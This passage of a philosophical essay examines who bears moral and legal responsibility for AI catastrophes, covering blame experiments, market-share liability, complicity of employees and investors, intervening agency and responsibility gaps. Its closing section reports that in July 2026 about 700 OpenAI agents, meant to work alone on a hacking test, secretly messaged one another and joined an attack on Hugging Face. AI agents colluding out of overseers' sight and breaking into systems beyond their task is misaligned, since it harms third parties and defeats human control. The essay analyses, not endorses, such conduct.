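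They compared the ratings with three models. In the matching model, blame is proportional to a player's error. In the counterfactual model, players who could have changed the result on their own get full blame, and everyone else gets none. The structural model uses Chockler and Halpern's formula, multiplied by 10. The table shows what each model predicts for a round that the team lost because two players were wrong by more than 2.

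| Player's error | Matching model | Counterfactual model | Structural model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The structural model fit participants' ratings best, with a median correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.46 for the counterfactual model and 0.42 for the matching model. It was the best fit for 52 of the 69 participants, and the matching model was best for the other 17. So almost nobody reasoned like a company that says it is innocent because the disaster would have happened anyway. The size of a player's error still mattered more than the structural model predicts, which suggests that people also give some weight to whether the player could have changed the result. *The allocation of responsibility amongst multiple causes* (Gerstenberg, 2009) reports a second experiment with similar findings.

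Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) argue that when people assign responsibility, they consider both whether someone made a difference and how important that person seemed to the outcome before anyone acted. If people judge companies the same way, the public might blame the leader of the AI industry more than a latecomer, even if both released systems equally capable of causing the disaster.

Participants judging a triangle-counting game tended to blame each player less when someone else's mistake would have been enough to lose the round. If the public treats companies the same way, a reckless company may face less criticism in a reckless industry than it would if it were the only reckless one. But how people assign blame doesn't show how much anyone deserves. The game also provides little evidence of how angry people would be after a real catastrophe, and participants had no information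 about the players' intentions or foresight.

### When nobody knows who did it

After an AI disaster, investigators might be unable to tell which company's system was to blame. California's courts have faced the same difficulty in cases involving guns and drugs. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), a Supreme Court of California case, two men hunting quail had both fired carelessly towards a companion 75 yards away. One pellet hit him in the eye and another in the lip. The pellet in his eye did most of the damage and had come from only one of the guns, but nobody could tell which.

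Normally a plaintiff has to prove who caused the injury, and here that would have let both men escape liability. The court decided that since both had been negligent, each had to prove that he hadn't caused the injury. Neither could, so each was liable for all the damage. Either man could therefore have to pay in full for an eye injury that, as far as anyone knew, he had an even chance of not having caused. The court thought this fairer than leaving the innocent plaintiff with nothing.

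*Summers* is harder to apply to a large industry. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a case before the same court, Judith Sindell had developed a tumour after her mother took the drug DES during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and after so many years nobody could say whose pills her mother had taken. Only five of them were before the court. The court refused to hold these five liable for the whole harm, as it had held the defendants in *Summers*, because quite possibly none of them had made the pills.

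Instead the court invented market-share liability. If Sindell sued companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug, each would pay a share of her damages equal to its share of the market, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills. If she won the $1 million she was asking for, a company with 20 percent of the market would owe $200,000. Justice Richardson objected in his dissent that a company could have to pay even though it very probably had nothing to do with her injury. The majority replied that each company would end up paying for roughly the harm its own pills had done. This is plausible if thousands of women sue, because the errors in individual cases should even out.

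The errors would not even out after a single AI catastrophe. A company with 20 percent of the market would pay 20 percent of the damages, even though its system either caused the disaster or did not. It would be paying for the risk it had imposed, and market share is a poor measure of that risk. Every company's DES was the same drug, but AI models differ, and a small company's model could be far more dangerous than a popular rival's. The Shapley value would be a better basis for dividing the damages if anyone could estimate the risks well enough to calculate it.

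Neither decision covers a company whose slower system clearly didn't cause the disaster. But the court in *Summers* mentioned an earlier case in which both drivers in a race were liable for an injury that only one of them had caused. On that principle, an AI company could be liable for helping to create the race even if its rival's system did all the damage. *Sindell* suggests limits to the principle, because the court held that drug companies had not acted together merely by relying on each other's tests and copying each other's marketing. Acting together would have required at least a tacit understanding, or knowingly helping or encouraging each other's wrongdoing. AI companies have made no agreement to race, much like the drug companies, but each speeds up because the others do, much like the drivers.

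## What responsibility falls on employees, funders and supporters?

An AI company can release a model only because thousands of people write its code, run its tests, supply its computers and pay its bills. If the model killed a billion people, almost any one of these contributors could truthfully say that the company would have released it without them. Employees can therefore excuse themselves by pointing to their colleagues, as a company does by pointing to its rivals. An employee may have better evidence for this excuse than the company does, since a popular employer usually has other applicants for the job.

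The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, used the term *problem of many hands* for the difficulty of holding any individual responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. He found this problem throughout modern government. He rejected the usual solutions of blaming whoever is in charge or blaming everyone together, and preferred to ask whether each official helped to cause the outcome and acted voluntarily.

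In *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem of many hands to computing, listing it among four barriers to holding anyone accountable for what computers do. The others are treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, argues that machine learning makes all four barriers higher.

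Employees are often right that someone else would have done their job. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, observes that this is more likely to be true in large organisations than in private life, because people there are often interchangeable. But if this excuses one engineer, it also excuses her replacement, and that engineer's replacement, until nobody is responsible for anything the company does. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other cause been sufficient. Like the NESS test, this makes two people each responsible when their fires burn down the same house.

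He also recommends being precise about what each person is responsible for. It may be impossible to find one person who caused all the environmental damage from the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, but it is much easier to find the people who failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, an employee at an AI company who approves a safety test without reading the results is responsible for doing so, whatever the model does later.

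Thompson admits that even after we have blamed everyone for their own mistakes, the disaster seems much bigger than all the mistakes put together. This is a problem for blame only if the total blame has to match the size of the harm, and there is no obvious reason why it should, since a small act of carelessness can have enormous results. It is a more serious problem for deterrence, because no penalty a court could impose on an engineer comes close to the harm a catastrophe would do.

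### Can a company be to blame when nobody in it is?

One response is to blame the company itself. The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that a group can be responsible for an outcome even though none of its members is, which he calls the problem of no hands. This might happen if an AI company's three directors voted separately on whether a new model was useful, secure against theft and aligned, and the company released any model that won a majority on all three questions.

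| | Useful? | Secure? | Aligned? | Passes every test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The company releases the model even though every director thinks it failed a test. If the model causes a disaster, each director can say they judged it unfit for release.

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think philosophers have been too quick to conclude that individuals escape responsibility in such cases. That seems right about this board. The directors could all see the votes, and any of them could have asked whether anybody wanted to release the model. They had also agreed to a voting rule that could produce this result, or had failed to change it. Thompson calls this *design responsibility*. People with the knowledge and power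 to correct a faulty organisation can be responsible for the resulting harm if they don't correct it.

He wants organisations to appoint particular people to look for such faults, so that everyone knows whom to blame if the faults aren't corrected. These overseers need to know the organisation well and be independent of it, but these requirements conflict because the people who know most about a company tend to work there or have friends who do. Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators the same access as employees is an attempt to satisfy both.

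Philosophers disagree about whether a company can be morally responsible at all. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) are sceptical, and they note that people who think robots can be responsible often argue from the supposed responsibility of corporations. Thompson thinks the answer has little practical importance, because we can fine a company even if it is not a moral agent, and if it is one, its members will still bear the cost of the fine and have to carry out the reforms. He objects only to blaming the organisation *instead of* its members, since that treats everyone from the chief executive to the newest recruit as equally guilty or equally innocent.

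Blaming a company needn't reduce its employees' responsibility, just as blaming one assassin doesn't reduce another's guilt. Consequentialists have another reason not to rely on blaming the company, since nobody could punish it after human extinction. Employees can help prevent extinction by refusing to do dangerous work.

Someone may also have to answer for a harm without being to blame for it. Cooper and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, under which a person is accountable if they have an enforceable duty to explain themselves to a forum that can question and perhaps punish them, such as a court, a regulator or a parliamentary committee. A company could make one executive accountable in this sense for its most dangerous model. That would give investigators someone to question, but it would not settle whether the engineers had done anything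 wrong.

### The excuses developers make

Griffin, Green and Welie argue in *Excuses, excuses* (2025) that AI developers are central to the industry but almost nobody treats them as moral decision-makers. According to Devdiscourse's *‘Problem of many hands’ shields AI developers from blame*, their article draws on 12 studies of developers and answers four excuses: intention, ignorance, compulsion and inevitability.

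According to the article, anyone who can foresee misuse of a system must at least try to design against it, even though some developers say they are responsible only for the uses they intended. The doctrine of double effect supports the article's position. Under the doctrine's requirement of proportion, a developer who has taken precautions may still have to show that the remaining risk is worth taking.

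Others plead that they can't predict how people will use AI. Griffin and colleagues answer that developers are best placed to anticipate misuse because they choose and refine the data. This answer is less convincing when the danger comes from the model itself. *Mele's Digital Zygote*, a paper on developers' responsibility for neural networks, points out that developers are usually blamed for negligence, which requires that they could have foreseen what the network would do. Whether they could is often in doubt. But under Thompson's standard, executives are responsible for a mistake they didn't foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. An engineer who doesn't know how a model might escape human control can still know that experts, including some of her colleagues, think it might.

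Compulsion is a better excuse in some jobs than in others. According to the article, managers do put real pressure on developers, but developers often have more discretion than they admit, for example in choosing a model's parameters or the threshold at which it counts a result as positive. Thompson uses Aristotle's example of a captain in a storm who must throw his cargo overboard or lose his ship. The captain still makes a choice, even though the storm limits his options. Some developers in the studies deliberately wrote bad code when their employers asked for unethical products.

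In an interview for Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, Griffin said that developers can quit or become whistleblowers, though whistleblowers often give up any future career. She wants companies or their chief executives to bear legal responsibility, and developers to account for their own choices. This division is sensible, but leaving or speaking out requires a greater sacrifice from some employees than from others. A junior employee whose visa depends on the job can claim to have had no real choice far more credibly than a senior researcher whom rivals would like to hire.

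The excuse of inevitability is that harms such as bias and unemployment are an unavoidable part of progress. The article answers that people who see a harm coming have all the more reason to reduce it. AI companies could agree, because many of their staff say they work there to reduce the harm. But these companies regard the technology itself as inevitable, because they think somebody will build it. This is the replaceability argument again, and telling people to reduce the harm does not answer it.

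The studies suggest that many developers have never had to defend their excuses to anyone. Some had strong convictions, while others admitted that they had never seriously considered what their code might do to society. Many wanted to discuss ethics but trusted few colleagues enough to ask. *Algorithmic Accountability as a Virtue or a Mechanism?* (2025), based on interviews with 17 AI developers, found that those who leaned towards consequentialism typically saw accountability as a form of quality assurance, which can improve a product but doesn't require anyone to ask whether they should be making it.

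Griffin's examples come mostly from ordinary software, such as the Dutch system that wrongly marked single mothers and people with foreign-sounding names as likely benefit fraudsters. She is dismissive of a "fully sentient robot apocalypse", but her answers to the excuses of ignorance and compulsion also apply to catastrophic risks, arguably with more force, because the more people a mistake could kill, the more trouble someone should take to avoid contributing to it.

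### Taking part and helping

If no excuse works, we still need to know what an employee or investor is guilty of, since most will not have caused a catastrophe alone. *Complicity* means being responsible for knowingly contributing to a wrong that others carry out, and philosophers disagree about what makes someone complicit.

Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* describes two common assumptions that the legal philosopher Kutz starts from: I am accountable for a harm only if I made a difference to it, and only if I could have controlled whether it happened. Members of a group that does something terrible can often truthfully say that they neither made a difference nor had control. Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) opens with examples of uncomfortable connections to harm, such as owning shares in a company that does business in a country that jails dissenters, or helping to design a car that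 the manufacturer knowingly sells with a dangerous fuel system.

On Kutz's account, I am accountable for what a group does if I intentionally take part in it, whether or not my part makes any difference. To take part intentionally, I have to see what I do as my share of something we are doing together. He applies this to the bombing of Dresden, where so many aircraft took part that removing one crew would hardly have changed how much of the city burned. He still holds every crew member accountable for the destruction, and he thinks that consequentialism and the deontological tradition founded by Immanuel Kant both have trouble explaining why they are.

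Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin give a more graduated account in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They argue that a person is complicit only if they did something that contributed, or might have contributed, to the wrong. How much blame they deserve depends on how essential the contribution was, what they knew, and how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. Lepora and Goodin also think complicity can be justified. After the Rwandan genocide, aid workers fed refugees in camps controlled by some of the killers, who used the aid to strengthen their position. The aid workers who stayed were helping the killers, but may still have been right to stay.

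Both accounts assume that the main party is doing something wrong. If Amodei is right that careful building is justified, nobody is complicit in it. The table applies the two accounts to four people who knowingly contribute to building superintelligence, on the assumption that building it at the present level of risk is wrong.

| Contributor | Kutz | Lepora and Goodin |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities engineer | Complicit | Heavily complicit if the work is hard to replace |
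| Safety researcher | Complicit if helping the company to build | Depends on whether the work speeds up the release |
| Investor | Complicit if backing the project, less clearly if just saving for a pension | Heavily complicit if the money pays for training |
| Cloud supplier | Probably not, if it sells to everyone on the same terms | Complicit, because the computers are essential |

Responsibility is easiest to assign to the capabilities engineer, who works on making models more powerful, because she knows what the company is building and wants it to succeed. If her project fails and the company deletes all her code, Kutz still holds her accountable for what the team does, because she took part in it. On Lepora and Goodin's view, she then deserves less blame, although her work might have mattered.

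The safety researcher is harder to judge. Lepora and Goodin would count it in his favour that he is trying to prevent a catastrophe. But if the company won't release a model until his team has approved it, his contribution is more essential than that of most engineers, and he probably knows more about the danger. If his approval lets the company release a model that is safer but still unacceptably dangerous, his good intentions reduce his complicity without removing it. Kutz would ask whether he sees his work as part of building the model. An outside researcher who published the same findings for every company to use would not be taking part in the same way.

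Investors differ just as much. Someone who pays for the next training run makes it possible. Someone who buys a few existing shares from another shareholder gives the company no money, and may only slightly raise the price at which it can sell new ones. A supplier might sell the company billions of dollars' worth of computing without caring how it is used. Under Kutz's test this indifference looks like a defence, which seems wrong when the supplier knows that the company could not train the model otherwise. Lepora and Goodin handle this case better. Some cloud companies also own shares in the AI companies they supply, which makes it hard for them to claim that they are only renting out machines.

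### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Carlsmith can't plead ignorance or compulsion. He believes that Anthropic could play an important part in human extinction, says that everyone who works there should face this, and took the job voluntarily. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he explains that he would help write the document describing how Claude should behave. He admits that this may not address the main danger, since most of the risk may come from AI systems that disobey such instructions. But obedient systems could also be dangerous if their instructions were bad.

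He thinks Anthropic's expected effect on the world is positive. Leading AI companies can study alarming behaviour in the most advanced models, share what they learn and support regulation with unusual credibility, and he considers Anthropic unusually likely to do these things. He believes this good outweighs the harm Anthropic does by helping to speed up the race and release risky systems. He is less sure of this than he would like to be, and is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing good at a crippling cost to its business. He was right to be wary, because the company dropped its pledge to pause three months after he wrote this.

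Even if Anthropic does more harm than good, Carlsmith doesn't think it follows that he should stay away, because he cares about the effect of his own work. Suppose a company adds 1 percentage point to the risk of extinction whether or not a particular researcher joins. Her safety work would reduce the risk by 0.0001 percentage points, but her other work would speed the company up and add 0.00004. On balance, she would prevent about 4,800 expected deaths by joining.

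In a footnote, Carlsmith warns that an employee generally makes an organisation better at whatever it already does, so someone who joins a harmful one will probably do harm. Any exception needs a specific argument that allows for bias.

The footnote then raises two further questions. The first is whether the job is deontologically permissible, which is a question for theories of complicity. The second is whether you should choose as though you were choosing for everyone who reasons as you do, as some decision theorists think. Suppose 500 people who worry about AI are persuaded by the same argument for joining Anthropic. One more safety researcher may be useful, but 500 would leave governments and non-profit organisations short of expertise, and might make the company look safer than it is. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic may already be absorbing too much of the field's talent, and says he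 is "mostly just biting the bullet" on adding to this.

He leaves both questions open. He relies on a fairly strong intuition that at least some people he knows are right to work on safety at AI companies, and he names Hubinger and another Anthropic researcher, Ethan Perez. If the intuition is reliable, it isn't enough to say that Anthropic does more harm than good and that nobody should work for such a company. The conclusion is modest, but the evidence for it is weak, because most of us find it hard to believe that people we like and admire are doing something wrong.

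In another footnote, Carlsmith considers whether the same decision theory requires Anthropic to stop building, because every company should follow the policy it wants the others to follow. He thinks it doesn't, because some rivals intend to keep building whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's choice is not suitably linked to theirs. That answer may work for a company, but it works less well for its employees. People who join AI companies to work on safety often know one another and have read the same essays, so they are much more likely to reason alike.

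### The critics

One critic said that Carlsmith's post reads like a complete justification for *not* working at Anthropic, followed by the opposite conclusion. The critic also thought Carlsmith had ignored the obvious alternative of working against the AI race, perhaps as a lobbyist, diplomat or public advocate for an international treaty on superintelligence.

This is a powerful objection for a consequentialist, since a job that does good can still be the wrong one if another would do more. In the earlier example of three companies, each percentage point added to the chance of a joint halt cut the risk by 0.18 points. If Carlsmith could raise the chance of such a halt by one in 100,000, he would prevent about 14,400 expected deaths, three times the 4,800 that the researcher prevents by joining a company. If he would be a poor diplomat and could raise it by only one in 400,000, he would prevent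 3,600 and should take the company job. Nobody can measure such tiny probabilities, so in practice the choice depends on judgements about what a person is good at.

Carlsmith does discuss a more general version of the objection. He agrees that restraining AI development is extremely important, but thinks some people should also be learning how to make AI safe, partly because the extra time gained through restraint would be for that work. He adds that companies can help bring about restraint by sharing evidence of danger. These are good reasons for somebody to do safety work, but they don't show that he should be the one to do it. He says much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, and chooses not to go into the details.

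A deontologist would care less about whether he could do more good elsewhere, because most deontologists think people may choose a worthwhile career that is not the best possible one. They would object that he is joining a wrongful project. A treaty campaign would avoid that objection even if it did less good than his safety work.

Carlsmith's critic accused him of straining to justify a decision that he knew, deep down, was unconscionable. The critic also cited an AI-generated review, which said the post underexplored how rationalisation might lead many safety researchers to the same convenient conclusion. Another reader replied that Carlsmith simply disagreed with his critic about which arguments were stronger. That reader is right that having a motive to believe an argument doesn't make it unsound. But Carlsmith's conclusion depends on estimates that nobody else can check, and a motive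 is a good reason to trust those estimates less.

Agreement among many thoughtful people is also weak evidence that their conclusion is correct, since they might have reached it because they all wanted interesting, well-paid jobs at the centre of events. A better safeguard is to decide beforehand what would change your mind. Carlsmith says that Anthropic may one day need to drop out of the race, but his post doesn't specify what conditions would make that a good idea, and one commenter asked him what they were. As other precautions, he arranged to write freely about AI in general without the company's approval, and he plans to keep his finances healthy enough that he could leave comfortably, though he accepts that money could still affect his judgement.

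### Does it depend on what the participant believes?

Many people who work at AI companies don't share Carlsmith's fears. *Deontological bars should reference the actor’s beliefs* (2026), a response to Alexander's essay on such rules, argues that this can matter morally. Nobody thinks there is a deontological bar against supporting a company that uses AI to help puppies, so if there is a bar against supporting leading AI companies, it must be because they are likely to cause extreme harm. The post concludes that people break this bar only if they believe the company they support is likely to cause such harm. Similarly, campaigners against AI don't break a bar on inciting violence unless they believe their campaign is fairly likely to lead to it. If someone is merely wrong about the danger, critics should say so and not accuse them of breaking a rule.

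A commenter objected that such rules are supposed to coordinate people with different beliefs and values, which they can't do if each person's beliefs determine whether the rule applies. The post's author replied that everyone can follow a single rule that mentions beliefs. For example, a host can forbid all guests to smash glasses on purpose, and a guest who drops one by accident has not broken the rule.

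Another commenter thought that "thou shalt not kill" would lose its force if people started adding conditions. The author answered that people already read it as a rule against murder, since hardly anyone thinks it forbids driving. This is a fair reply, but it shifts from what a person believes to what they intend. Unlike a murderer, an engineer who thinks her company has a 20 percent chance of killing everybody doesn't intend to kill, so a rule that covered only intended harm would never apply to her.

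Suppose the bar depends only on what people believe about the risk, and three engineers take the same job. Ana has studied the arguments for a year and puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1 percent. Tom gives the same figure, but only because he has never looked into it. Mei puts the risk at 20 percent and hopes to reduce it. The bar would allow Ana and Tom to take the job but forbid Mei, so Tom would have a good reason to avoid learning what Mei knows.

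The usual reply is that culpable ignorance is no excuse. For Thompson, ignorance excuses people only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and how careful they need to be depends partly on how much is at stake. Lazar's standard for judging risks, which assumes an appropriate amount of research, gives a similar result. If such research would have raised Tom's estimate to 10 percent, the bar should apply to him as though he already believed it. An engineer at a company whose chief executive warns about catastrophic risks has clearly been alerted to the need to look into them. A customer who pays for a chatbot to help with her homework has had much less warning and contributes much less.

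Ana is still not to blame if she did her research properly, even if the true risk is 20 percent. She would be doing something objectively wrong without being at fault, like Lazar's unlucky firefighter. People who think she is mistaken should argue with her about the risk, as the post recommends, and may still want the law to stop her. They can justify stopping her without showing that she is wicked, just as a safety inspector can justify closing a building without showing that its owner is.

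On the belief-relative view, her job could become impermissible if she later saw internal test results that convinced her the risk was 10 percent, even if her work stayed the same. By then she might also have close friends at the company and shares that she would lose by leaving, which would give her a strong incentive not to look too closely at the results.

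## Does responsibility end when the harm passes through another person's choice, or the AI's own?

Suppose Ana stays in her job, her company releases its model, and a terrorist uses it to design a virus that kills a million people. Ana and the company can say that the terrorist killed those people. If the model instead ignores its instructions and spreads a virus itself, they can say that the model did it, against their wishes.

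Both defences appeal to *intervening agency*, a free choice by another agent that comes between an act and the harm. For consequentialists, such a choice matters only because it affects how likely the harm is. Lawyers and many deontologists give it more importance.

### How a free act breaks the chain

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic account in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They held that when a second person acts freely, deliberately and with knowledge of the facts, intending the harm, that act ordinarily breaks the causal chain back to the first person. In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into bracken. The fire is about to go out when another man, acting independently, pours petrol on it, and the forest burns down. The man who poured the petrol caused the forest fire. If a light breeze had revived the flames instead, the smoker would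 have caused it.

Someone who acts under threat isn't acting freely, and a nurse who unknowingly gives a patient a poisoned drug isn't informed, so neither breaks the chain of causation. Hart and Honoré also recognised that people can be responsible for giving others a reason or an opportunity to do harm. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), an English court held a decorator liable for jewellery stolen from his client's house after he left the front door unlocked while he went out to buy wallpaper. The thief acted freely and deliberately, but the purpose of locking the door was to keep thieves out. An AI company that fails to protect its model from thieves is in much the same position as the decorator.

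Some deontologists have considered building a similar idea into the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing. Warren Quinn suggested that the doctrine should not cover distant harmful effects of our actions if they are due more directly to the "wrongful agency of persons" closer to the harm. On a natural reading, a company would still have a reason not to help the terrorist, but one no stronger than its reason to prevent a similar harm it had nothing to do with.

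MacAskill and Mogensen reject this suggestion. They grant that it often sounds wrong to say someone did a harm that another person carried out. Saying that Charles Manson killed many people suggests that he held the knife, when his followers did. But nobody hesitates to say that Hitler and Stalin killed millions, because everyone already knows that they acted through others. They conclude that we hesitate in other cases only to avoid giving a false impression, and that the hesitation has no moral significance. They cite Philippa Foot, who wrote that having someone killed is not strictly killing him but "seems just the same morally speaking".

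Manson, Hitler and Stalin all wanted the killings and got other people to carry them out, so Hart and Honoré could hold them responsible too. These examples prove that another person's free choice doesn't always end responsibility, but they leave open whether that choice makes a difference when the first person dreads what the second will do. The dealer in Arms Trader is a better test because he may not want civilians to die. But he knows who his customer is and what the customer is planning, whereas an AI company knows only that a few of its many users will probably want to do something terrible.

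A good deal depends on who is right. In the earlier example, a company faces a 4 percent risk of catastrophe from its own system and a 6 percent risk from its rivals' systems, and it counts harm it does three times as heavily as harm it allows. Suppose that 3 of the 4 percentage points from its own system come from people misusing it and 1 comes from the system acting against its makers' wishes. Stopping scores 11, and lower scores are better.

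| How the company counts the harm | Misuse | System acts alone | Rivals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are harms it does | 3 × 3 = 9 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Misuse has a reduced weight | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 6 | 15 |
| Misuse is a harm it allows | 3 × 1 = 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Both are harms it allows | 3 × 1 = 3 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 6 | 10 |

The company may build only if it can treat both kinds of harm as ones it merely allows. Quinn's qualification doesn't cover the system's own misbehaviour, because he wrote about the wrongful agency of *persons*. It would still be enough if that misbehaviour accounted for less than half a point of the risk. Otherwise the company also has to show that a machine's choice can break the chain of responsibility.

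### Bullets, logs and informers

Intervening agents may reduce responsibility without ending it. Philosophers have examined this middle position closely in a debate about war. Suppose a country is fighting an unjust war. Most people think that its victims may kill its soldiers in self-defence but may not kill the civilians who make the soldiers' bullets, although the soldiers could not fight without the bullets. Adam Hosein proposes that a person's responsibility for a harm decreases with each free choice that comes between the person and the harm. On his account, the choices of politicians, generals and soldiers leave the munitions worker with too little responsibility to give the victims a right to kill her.

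Hosein's proposal can handle short chains. If a man announces that he is going to kill someone and nags a friend into lending him a gun, the friend is only one step from the killing, and the victim may use lethal force against the friend if nothing else will work. If a Nazi officer orders a mayor to shoot a citizen and threatens to shoot several others if he refuses, the mayor has so little freedom that his choice hardly reduces the officer's responsibility.

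The idea that each intervening choice reduces a person's responsibility is harder to defend for longer chains. Imagine that ten people find a small fire in a house and decide to make it bigger, knowing that the owner is trapped inside. They stand in a line and pass logs to the person at the end, who throws them on the fire. Nine other people's choices come between the first person and the fire. If each choice removed a tenth of her remaining responsibility, she would be left with about 39 percent of it. But if all ten had stood around the fire and thrown logs on it themselves, each would have been fully responsible. It is hard to believe that standing in a line instead removes about three-fifths of her responsibility.

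Hosein's defenders could reply that people who carry out a shared plan are all responsible for it, however they arrange themselves, and that distance matters only for those outside the plan. But suppose a man tells the Nazi authorities that his neighbours are hiding a Jewish woman. He takes no part in the raid, and a long series of officials must act before she dies in a camp. He still seems fully responsible for her death.

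Causal distance may seem important because it usually makes harm harder to foresee. A shop assistant who sells a gun has little idea what the customer will do with it, while someone who lends a gun for a robbery knows exactly how it will be used. But extra people in the chain don't always make the harm less likely. Four relay runners are more likely to get a baton to the finish than one runner covering the whole course alone. If foresight explains our reactions, the number of intermediaries doesn't matter in itself.

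An AI company has a somewhat better defense than a munitions worker, because the purpose of a bullet is to kill, while most people use AI models harmlessly. But a company with enough users can foresee that somebody will misuse its model, even if it can't foresee who. Suppose that one user in ten million would try to make a weapon of mass destruction with the model's help, and that each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. With a billion users, there would be 100 attempts and a nearly 10 percent chance that at least one would succeed.

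A company that builds an AI model may be able to stop people from misusing it. If the company runs the model on its own computers, it can watch for dangerous requests and refuse them, but its computers also carry out part of any misuse it fails to block. If it publishes the model's weights, it gives up that control, so it has to consider all the likely misuses before publishing.

In either case, nobody has yet misused the model when the company decides to release it. If other people's choices reduced the company's responsibility only once they were made, the company would be fully responsible when it decides. Hosein therefore has to hold that future choices can already reduce the company's responsibility.

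### Can an AI break the chain?

A terrorist is plainly an agent, but it is much less clear whether an AI system is one. To count as one under Hart and Honoré's rule, it would have to act freely and deliberately and know what it was doing. AI agents write out their options, compare them and pick one, which at least resembles deliberation.

Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, argue that the resemblance is misleading. They say responsibility requires a capacity for intention, moral understanding and repair, which AI systems lack because they optimise mathematical functions rather than moral values. They worry that companies will escape scrutiny by saying that the algorithm made the decision. Their main example is a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth, which allegedly used an algorithm with a 90 percent error rate to deny care to elderly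 patients. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made all the decisions, which suggests that a company can point to human intermediaries as well as to an algorithm.

A moral agent has to care about doing the right thing, and an AI system might not. It might notice that an act would hurt someone, and reason fluently about whether the act was justified, without caring at all. This is a better reason to doubt that an AI system is a moral agent than the fact that it can be described mathematically. One could describe a brain mathematically too, so such a description doesn't show that a system lacks intentions.

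If AI systems are not moral agents, their choices can't end their builders' responsibility for harm in the way another person's choice can. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a town is not excused by the fact that the tiger chooses its victims. Similarly, in the Ambulance case, MacAskill and Mogensen did not excuse the community on the grounds that a machine was driving.

Suppose instead that a future AI is a full moral agent. We don't usually hold parents responsible for murders committed by their adult children, and the AI's builder might compare itself to a parent. But parents don't form their child's character by running millions of trials and reinforcing the results they like. Nor do they usually have a child while believing there is a one-in-ten chance it will kill everyone. Hosein's treatment of the mayor also suggests that the more a company has shaped what its AI wants, the less independent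 the AI's choices are, and the less they can reduce the company's responsibility. The company could answer that nobody meant to give a disobedient AI the motives it acts on. That may be true, but people can be responsible for harm they didn't intend, as an engineer can be when a bridge collapses.

### The responsibility gap

A better defence for the builder doesn't require the AI to be guilty of anything. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. The makers of a machine that learns can't fully predict or control it, because its behaviour depends on what it learns. When such a machine causes harm, there may be no one who is responsible, which Matthias called a *responsibility gap*.

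Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Rao, in *Why the Responsibility Gap is Not a Compelling Objection*, an Oxford student's prize essay, sets it out roughly like this:

1. For some war crimes that autonomous weapons commit, nobody is morally responsible.
2. It is legitimate to use a weapon only if somebody is responsible for any wrongful harm that results.
3. So armies should not use autonomous weapons.

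Sparrow thought the responsibility gap was a reason not to use the machines at all, so a builder can't easily use it as an excuse. A company that says nobody will be responsible for what its AI does gives everyone else a reason to stop it.

One can reject the second premise. Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill 100 civilians in a campaign and autonomous weapons would kill only 50. If we used soldiers so that somebody could be blamed, 50 more civilians would be wrongly killed. Most consequentialists would use the weapons, unless the loss of accountability made armies more careless later. Even a deontologist who cares about the civilians' rights has reason to prefer fewer violations, though nobody could be blamed for them.

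Rao attacks the first premise. He argues that people who deploy a weapon knowing that it will probably commit war crimes are responsible for them, and so are people who were grossly negligent. Developers are responsible if the failure was of a known type and they had not ruled it out with sufficient confidence, even if they couldn't predict exactly how or why the machine would fail. If a weapon mistakes civilians for soldiers, its makers can't excuse themselves by saying they never expected it to mistake those particular civilians. The only remaining cases are freak accidents, which also happen with guns.

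Rao limits the argument to weapons with fairly specific tasks and excludes machines with instructions as general as helping a state to win a war. Companies that want to build superintelligence are aiming for something at least that general. A commenter on Rao's essay objected that, according to results by Alan Turing and others, the designer of a program can't know everything it will do except in trivial cases. But a builder who knows she can't predict a machine and releases it anyway is still responsible for taking that risk, even if she could never have guessed what the machine would do.

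*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that AI creates no new responsibility gap. If we look for responsible individuals, we run into the familiar problem of many hands, and if we stop looking for individuals, we have to accept that groups can be responsible. This seems right about a company in which hundreds of people each carelessly approved part of a dangerous system. But if everyone took proper care and the machine still killed somebody, there is no blame to assign. Someone may still owe compensation, perhaps because they profited from the machine or agreed in advance to pay for its mistakes. AI can cause such blameless accidents, but if a company puts the chance of its product killing everybody at 10 percent, it could hardly call those deaths a blameless accident.

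### What the agents did at Hugging Face

A real case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main outside account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

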